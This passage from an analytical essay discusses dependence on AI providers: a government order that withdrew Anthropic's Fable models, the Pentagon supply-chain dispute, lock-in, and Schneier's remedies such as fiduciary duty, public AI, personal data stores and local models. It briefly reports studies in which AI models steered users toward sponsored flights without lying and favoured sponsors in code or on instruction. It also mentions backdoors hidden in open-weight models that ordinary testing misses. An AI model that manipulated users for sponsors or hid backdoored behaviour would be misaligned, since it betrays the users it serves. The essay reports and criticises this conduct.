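Suppose also that the firm could keep a second provider's model tested and ready for $50,000 a year, and that this backup would save all the revenue. The backup pays for itself if the chance of a similar shutdown is above about 26% a year ($50,000 divided by $190,000). If the second model works less well and saves only half the revenue, the chance must be above 53%. A firm that worries only about government orders might reasonably decide not to pay, although a backup also helps with ordinary outages and price rises.

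A simpler precaution was available in June. *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, an article on the technology site devtake, advised developers to switch to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, which the order did not cover, and to keep another vendor's model ready. Few firms can have built much that worked only on Fable, since it had been out for three days. The danger would be greater with a model that firms had used for a year. A second American provider gives limited protection, because the same government can restrict both. An open-weight model that a firm runs on its own machines is safer in this respect, since no provider can switch it off.

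Export controls may also give customers new duties. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their users.

### When the state is the customer

Earlier in 2026, the US Department of Defense had been the dependent party. Anthropic insisted that the department could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that, within the law, it alone should decide how to use what it bought. OpenAI had replaced Anthropic as a supplier by 3 March, when Sanders and Schneier (2026) discussed the dispute in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant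 for suppliers that could endanger national security.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

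The argument that persuaded the majority is close to Schneier's complaint about the iPhone and the Kindle. The Pentagon had the same worry as a Kindle owner but, unlike a Kindle owner, could punish its supplier.

People disagree about whether Anthropic should have set limits at all. *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (80,000 Hours, 2026) tries to answer the three charges in its title. Brad Littlejohn, a conservative writer, thought Anthropic's limits were reasonable and the government's response was a tantrum, but in *The Rise of Techno-feudalism* he was disturbed that a private company could dictate terms to the public's representatives on a technology essential to national security.

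Sanders and Schneier side with neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon. In the version of their essay on Schneier's blog, *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, they write that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, it needs new laws against them. If people dislike the government forcing companies to accept unsafe uses, they should strengthen the law on government purchasing. They expect the Pentagon to pursue military strength and Anthropic to pursue customers' confidence, and they warn against assuming that either is serving the public. In 2012 Schneier wanted governments to impose duties on the lords, and he and Sanders now call for laws that bind the government as well. The weakness of their proposal is that until Congress passes such laws, a supplier's terms may be one of the few limits on what the military does with a model.

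### What it costs to leave

Lock-in is whatever makes it hard for a user to move to another provider. In *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) expect AI to lock users in as social media did. Assistants ask for more and more personal "context" because it helps them give better answers. If people can't take that context to a competitor, they are stuck, much as people stay on a social network where they have spent years building a following. Sanders and Schneier also note that most Americans who use AI daily do so through free products from a handful of companies, which have every incentive to do what the social platforms did.

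The comparison between a social media following and an AI assistant's context is only partly convincing. Facebook would have been hard to leave even with a perfect export tool, because a following consists of other people, and exporting a file doesn't move them. An assistant's context is information about one person, who could copy it or tell it to a new assistant, so an AI provider can lock users in only by making that context hard to extract.

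The site AI Productivity argued the opposite in *George Hotz Argues Closed-Source AI Creates a New Feudal Class System*, saying that medieval serfs couldn't switch lords but a user can switch from ChatGPT to Claude in about thirty seconds. This is about right for someone who occasionally asks a chatbot for a recipe. It is less true of a person whose assistant has months of their plans and medical history, because rebuilding all that with a new provider would take longer. Still, the paying users in the *Beyond Benchmarks* survey who said they would react to a price rise apparently don't feel trapped, although they might not do what they said.

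To switch providers, firms that have built a model into their products have to rewrite the instructions they give it, test the results again and have their lawyers and security staff approve the new supplier. Catal and colleagues found favouritism in model-written code, which adds to what a firm has to move.

Schneier's essay on Fable suggests another drawback of dependence. He distinguishes a model from its "harness", the ordinary software that gives it tools and determines how it is used. A firm with a good harness can get strong results from cheaper models, and Schneier mentions a group that matched Fable's performance by having several such models work together. Fable needs much less of a harness and less expertise from its user. A firm that relies on it may therefore never build a good harness, and would have to build one if it moved to a weaker model.

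Market figures show that businesses do adopt new providers. The newsletter Forward Future cites data from Ramp, a corporate-card company, in which 34.4% of businesses had adopted Anthropic and 32.3% had adopted OpenAI. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI largely because of its programming tool, Claude Code. But a business can pay for both, so these figures do not show how many left OpenAI or what leaving cost them.

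Sanders and Schneier provided one of the better arguments against the idea that customers are locked in. In a passage of their Pentagon essay that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, they wrote that the best models perform about equally well and overtake each other every few months. A customer who leaves one leading provider for another therefore loses little in quality. Their warning about context can still hold, because two equally good assistants can have very different amounts of information about a user, but it depends almost entirely on whether users can move that context to another provider.

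In July, Schneier and Sanders (2026) raised a broader worry in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*. They argued that AI companies want to capture the value that entire industries create, and that opposition to data centres distracts from the companies' political and financial influence. In the version on the blog Schneier on Security, *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, they call this concentration of power and wealth "the greatest existential risk facing society today".

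Easy switching is a weak answer to that. A user who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic puts pressure on OpenAI's prices but does little to reduce AI companies' collective influence on legislation. A worker replaced by an AI system gains nothing from the employer being able to choose among three suppliers. But calling this the greatest existential risk is a much stronger claim, which would need a comparison with other dangers, such as the cyberattacks Schneier himself expects from these models.

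### Who calls it feudal

The closest match to Schneier's 2012 argument comes from Ben Brooks, who wrote in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025) that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could create a new form of digital feudalism. He said users would be unable to meaningfully inspect, adapt or control the services they rely on, which is almost the same complaint Schneier made about Gmail and the iPad.

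George Hotz, founder of the driver-assistance company comma.ai, went further in *Closed Source AI = Neofeudalism*, published on his blog, the singularity is nearer, on 30 March 2026. According to a summary of the post, Hotz argues that companies use talk of safety to justify keeping models on their own servers, which makes users into serfs. He also thinks that control of AI differs from control of nuclear weapons because AI can generate new inventions, so its owners' lead would keep growing and could create a "permanent underclass". AI Productivity adds that Hotz blames the structure of the AI companies rather than the character of the people who run them, and criticises him for giving no figures or concrete examples of harm.

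Schneier thought that the lords' protection was real and that most people were right to accept it, while Hotz treats safety largely as a pretext for control. Glasswing's partners found thousands of serious flaws, which counts against Hotz's view. Schneier's suspicion that Anthropic couldn't afford a general release anyway gives Hotz some support. The underclass Hotz describes also goes well beyond anything in the 2012 essay.

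Littlejohn and the columnist Joel Kotkin use feudalism to describe the relationship between companies and the state. Littlejohn defines it as a system in which large property-holders, rather than the public's recognised representatives, hold political power. His model is fifteenth-century England, where a weak king, Henry VI, relied on rich noblemen to govern, and one of them, the Earl of Warwick, became powerful enough to install and depose kings. A couple of months after the Pentagon dispute, Littlejohn wrote that the government needed Anthropic more than Anthropic needed the government. That is hard to accept, at least as a general rule, because Anthropic obeyed the June order the same day.

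Kotkin had argued since 2020 that technology companies own the "digital territory" on which modern workers depend, as Marriott (2025) summarised in The Times. This is an economic claim of the kind Morozov criticised, and has little to do with security. In October 2026 Kotkin turned to politics, writing in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026) that the big technology companies are more powerful than any state except China. He compared their owners to the barons who confronted King John at Runnymede, with no new Magna Carta in prospect. The comparison is awkward because the barons at Runnymede forced the charter on the king, while Kotkin complains that nobody restrains the companies' owners.

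Kotkin's evidence is that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than countries such as Italy or Canada. This seems to compare a company's market value with a country's yearly output, which are different kinds of quantity, and neither measures who can give orders to whom. Four months before his article, the US government made one of the leading AI companies withdraw its two best models.

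## Proposed remedies: legal duties, public models and user control

In 2013 Schneier asked for a new Magna Carta, and in 2026 Kotkin found that there still wasn't one. Many of Schneier's AI proposals extend what he wanted for phones and cloud services, though he added publicly built models later. He doesn't mention feudalism in the AI proposals, so the links to his earlier proposals are inferences from their content.

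### The 2012 and 2013 proposals

In 2012 Schneier wanted governments to limit what cloud companies could do with people's data, to let people demand its deletion, and to make companies liable when they mishandled it. In June 2013 he added two short-term measures. People should stay legally free to modify their own hardware, software and data files, and governments should preserve net neutrality, the principle that internet providers treat all traffic alike. Both would limit how far companies could exploit users and might let competition help restrain them. Until the law changed, he could only advise people to choose carefully whom to trust and to avoid being extreme in any way, because companies mostly cut off outliers. He admitted that this advice was not much solace.

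By October 2013 Schneier was calling for laws that would make companies disclose what they do, and for courts, legislatures and the press to oversee them. In the longer term he wanted to reduce differences in power by giving individuals more privacy and making companies and governments reveal more. He proposed a new Magna Carta that would restrict corporations as the original had restricted governments.

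These proposals rest on the historical claim that centralised states and the rule of law gave both lords and vassals more stability than their early, improvised bargains had. Schneier thought governments could do the same for the internet. The Magna Carta is a poor fit for this history because it is a precedent for lords restraining a ruler.

Readers objected immediately in the comments on the blog version, Schneier's *Feudal Security* (2012). Peter Donis wrote that kings lost power to their lords as feudalism developed, which would be a bad sign for a plan that relies on the king. That did happen at times, as Littlejohn's example of the Earl of Warwick shows, but strong central states eventually emerged. Geoffrey Kidd raised the problem of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it. His objection is more serious because it doesn't depend on medieval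 history.

### Legal duties for AI companies

In the 2025 version of *AI and Trust*, Schneier calls for transparency laws that would make companies reveal when they use AI, how they trained it and what biases it has. Other laws would address the double-agent problem by limiting how much an assistant may spy on its user and when it may manipulate them. He also wants safety rules, and minimum security standards for AI systems and the computers they run on. Regulators would need to be able to detect violations, and penalties would need to be large enough to change companies' behaviour.

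Transparency would partly answer Schneier's 2012 complaint about audits, and security standards would make tampering by outsiders harder, but the proposals are weakest on detection. A company could publish everything about its training while an operator's private instructions still favoured one airline, so somebody would have to test the assistant that customers use. Schneier says that integrity needs fundamental research, including ways to measure it and detect breaches. Some of these laws would therefore require checks that engineers don't yet know how to do well.

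Schneier wants the rules to bind companies and the people who run them, not the AI. He argues that people build, train and control AI systems, so a law addressed to the AI repeats the error of treating a service as a person. Such a law could also give companies an excuse to deny responsibility. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), an essay he wrote with Sanders, gives the example of Air Canada, which withdrew a discount that its chatbot had promised a customer. The airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Schneier's complaint that lawmakers regulate AIs instead of the humans behind them seems unfair to the EU's AI Act, which places most of its duties on companies that provide or use AI systems.

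In his 2023 talk, Schneier also proposed a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the user's interest. Doctors, lawyers and accountants owe this duty because they need unusual access to people's private affairs, and a personal AI assistant would need such access too. A short essay in Herald Corp, worded much like the talk, puts the duty on the company that controls the assistant. The 2025 version does not include the proposal.

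In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) turn fiduciary duty into a procedure for designers. A designer studies the setting in which the system will work, identifies the people it should serve and assesses their best interests. The designer must then be loyal to those interests and take appropriate care. Benthall and Shekman think this could help where consent is an incomplete safeguard because the technology is too complex for people to understand.

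A fiduciary duty would cover cases where an AI system steers users without lying to them. In the flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues, models promoted expensive sponsored flights without making false statements about them. A human fiduciary who did that for a hidden payment would be in serious trouble. It is harder to identify whom the system should serve when an employer uses AI to screen job applicants, because the employer is the client but the applicant can't avoid the system. The duty also wouldn't have helped users in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable on government orders.

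### The Munich ruling on Google

Courts have already begun to impose liability. In January 2026, a Google search for a German publishing house and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview (a summary written by Google's AI) containing accusations that the publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and changed its name to avoid detection. The publisher said that Google's AI had mixed in information about unrelated companies. When its lawyers complained on 2 February, Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. Three weeks later it asked for more information.

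On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims. Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). The court rejected part of the publisher's application and ordered the publisher and its subsidiary to pay a fifth of the court costs between them.

Under German law, an ordinary search engine is only indirectly responsible for the pages it lists and becomes liable only after someone reports an obvious violation, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* The Munich court held Google directly responsible for its AI Overviews, because an overview is new text and can contain claims that appear in none of its sources. Earlier courts had spared search engines broad monitoring duties because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich court saw no such need for AI Overviews, since ordinary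 links already make the web navigable. It also rejected the defence that users can check the answer. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court also reasoned that treating the overviews as search results would leave victims without any legal remedy.

The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No court appears to have decided that appeal by early December. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may consider the question through another case, because a higher court in Hamm found a similar duty in unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal. Vetrugno also cites similar 2025 rulings from Hamburg and Frankfurt, although the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle.

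Schneier and Sanders welcomed the Munich decision. They compare Google's overviews to a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints, rather than a phone company, which only carries other people's words. They argue that the law would reward companies for replacing human writers or doctors with AI if doing so let them escape liability. They estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. The estimate assumes that every search produces an overview, so the real number must be lower, though probably still very large.

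The party that won in Munich was an outsider whom Google's AI had defamed, not someone who depended on Google's protection. The Air Canada passenger is closer to the users in Schneier's 2012 essay, but that case was also about a false statement. Liability for falsehoods gives companies a reason to reduce errors. It does much less to address accurate but biased recommendations or to help users who can't leave.

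### Public AI

Legal duties leave companies in charge of the models, so Schneier also wants public AI, meaning models that academics, non-profit groups or governments build for the public and that individuals can run. He wants these models to be subject to political accountability, available to everyone and open for others to build on. A company's model doesn't count, even if it is free to use or a government has licensed it, and an open-source model doesn't automatically count either. Schneier doesn't insist on publishing all the training data. He imagines a medical model trained on everyone's health records, and those records would have to stay private.

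In his 2024 essay *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier compares public AI models to public roads and the postal service. A public model would guarantee access and set a standard of price, quality and ethics that companies had to match. It would give people an alternative to corporate models and would not need advertisers. The public would also have a say in who gets access when there isn't enough computing power for everyone. Anthropic made a similar decision about access alone when it chose the members of Project Glasswing.

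The Swiss model Apertus is the main example in Sanders and Schneier (2026), *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*. Swiss public servants and university researchers built it from appropriately licensed data, using existing public supercomputers and renewable energy. Sanders and Schneier consider it far better than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on transparency, sustainability and compliance with EU rules. They concede that it "doesn't seriously compete" with those companies' latest models on performance tests, but give no scores.

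That gap is large, and a public model can put pressure on companies only if their dissatisfied customers would use it. Apertus is good evidence that public institutions can build a model under strict rules, but it doesn't show that many people would leave ChatGPT for it. It might still suit a government office that cares more about copyright and transparency than about having the most capable model.

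Sanders and Schneier prefer this approach to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They fear that the government would then relax regulations and suppress competition to protect its investment. They point to Norway, where they think dependence on oil companies has held back climate policy.

#### Nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic

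In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the US should take over the two companies if they fail financially. In June, they had written that public AI did not mean seizing corporate AI, but this proposal comes close to that. They think the companies could fail because models cost a lot to train and lose their value within months, the best ones perform similarly, and competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. Both companies had filed in June to sell shares to the public. Schneier and Sanders admit that they don't know when a collapse might come.

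One proposal would split each AI company in two. Public research laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, much as national laboratories develop other technology. Local or regional utilities would run the computing, with strict rules on what they could charge. The models would not be funded by advertisers and would be trained only on properly licensed data.

One objection is that taxpayers would take on costs that investors had refused. Schneier and Sanders reply that a service can be useful to many people without earning investors a return. They also propose saving money by paying researchers civil-service salaries and avoiding rival training runs. The lower salaries might drive away the researchers who make the companies worth rescuing, although Schneier and Sanders seem willing to accept some departures.

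### Would the state become the lord?

A government that runs an assistant could monitor users, bias answers and cut off people's access. Much of the case against trusting such a government comes from Schneier himself. In October 2013 he counted governments as well as corporations among the feudal lords. *Essays* (Schneier 2026) lists more recent warnings, most of them co-written. He and Cindy Cohn wrote that mass surveillance had become a routine tool of American law enforcement. Sanders and Schneier criticised the US government's lack of transparency about its own AI after the government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses, 70% more than in the last year of the Biden administration.

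*The AI Autocrat*, which Schneier wrote with Seva Gunitsky for Foreign Affairs in October 2026, opens with a Russian television editor who interrupted the news in 2022 to protest the invasion of Ukraine. Two years later, the propagandist Margarita Simonyan said that a growing number of RT's presenters were not real people. Artificial presenters can't protest, so a state that uses them has fewer people who might refuse to cooperate.

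Schneier and Sanders answer that companies are worse. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) quotes their view that the US government is "by no means a perfect beacon of transparency", but that leaving AI entirely to Silicon Valley is too risky. This is not very reassuring after June 2026, when a government letter was enough to make Anthropic shut off its best models.

The design of public AI offers a better answer. Schneier wants public models to exist alongside private ones, so that people could leave either, and he wants individuals to be able to run the public models themselves. A government can't easily switch off or secretly change a copy on someone's own computer, provided the copy was sound to begin with.

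Nationalisation is harder to defend on these grounds. Congressional oversight and regional computing would spread power somewhat, but the same government would own two leading laboratories and regulate their competitors. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic could refuse to let the military use its models for mass surveillance, which a government agency would find much harder to do.

### Personal data stores

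Schneier has also worked on technology that would give users more control directly. *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (Schneier, 2025) proposes keeping personal data in a store separate from any AI model. An assistant would need the user's permission to read or change particular records. The user could see who had looked at the data, correct mistakes, withdraw permission and let another company's model use the same store. Outsiders, such as a bank considering a loan, would need a way to verify that the data was accurate, and the store would have to be easy enough for people with no security training to use.

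Schneier works on such a system at Inrupt, so he has a professional stake in this remedy. The system builds on Solid, a protocol for personal data stores from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web. Schneier calls Solid a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. Inrupt's Active Wallet would combine a person's data with general information to answer questions and eventually act on the person's behalf. In May, Schneier (2025) reported on his blog that Inrupt had completed a successful trial with Visa and was setting up a test environment for merchants, banks and AI companies. Adoption still seems to be at an early stage. Dasgupta, Bappy and Seneviratne (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Personal AI*, note that people still treat Solid's stores as passive places to keep data.

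A separate store of personal context would help most with lock-in, because users could take that context to a competitor. But the store would work only if AI providers connected to it, and providers that benefit from lock-in have little reason to connect. Users who withdraw permission also can't recall data a provider has already copied, so they would still need the deletion rights Schneier wanted in 2012.

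Schneier also thinks an assistant couldn't easily manipulate people who can see and correct the data it uses. This seems too optimistic, because an assistant can favour a sponsor's flight without knowing anything personal about the customer, and customers who look through their own data won't find the sponsor's instructions there.

### Running models at home

A user can also run the model themselves. Schneier and Sanders write that large open models can run on private clouds and powerful servers, and smaller ones on a laptop or even a phone. The user's conversations then don't have to go to an AI provider, and no provider can withdraw the model. The user also writes the standing instructions, which matters because the open-weight models that Maier and colleagues tested favoured sponsors quite often when instructed to. Publishing a model's parameters therefore doesn't by itself ensure that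 the model serves the user's interests.

People can use more than one model. In ISMG's *Why an AI Harness May Matter More Than the Latest Model*, a July 2026 interview, Schneier described software that sends some tasks to an expensive leading model and others to a cheaper local one. A firm with such software could replace a provider that raised its prices or could no longer offer a model because of a government order. But someone has to build and maintain the software, and a firm that rents it must also trust the company that supplies it.

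Local models also bring security risks. Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, warned in October that someone who modifies an open-weight model can hide harmful behaviour in it that ordinary testing misses. Users therefore have to consider where a model came from and who has changed it, and keep the surrounding software secure.

People who run their own models have to handle their own security, as computer owners once did. Schneier thought most people were better off leaving that to Apple or Google. A bank with a security department may reasonably decide to run its own models, but someone without that expertise probably shouldn't. For most people, the realistic form of user control is a data store that someone else secures and that several competing assistants can use.

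### Money and politics

Schneier returned to several of these remedies in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (30 November 2026). He wants to make AI companies liable for the effects of their products, tax and regulate the harm they cause to others, build public AI, and break up technology monopolies. He doubts that much of this will happen, writing that "as long as money controls politics, very little will get done." He also suggests that some of it may require going outside the market system.

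Schneier ended his 2012 essay by urging governments to step in. By 2026 he was much closer to the view of Kidd, the reader who had replied "regulatory capture". His pessimism applies most strongly to public AI, nationalisation and breakups, which need legislators to spend money or confront powerful companies. It applies less to liability, which does not always need new legislation. The Munich court ruled against Google under existing German law, in a case that began with one publisher's complaint.
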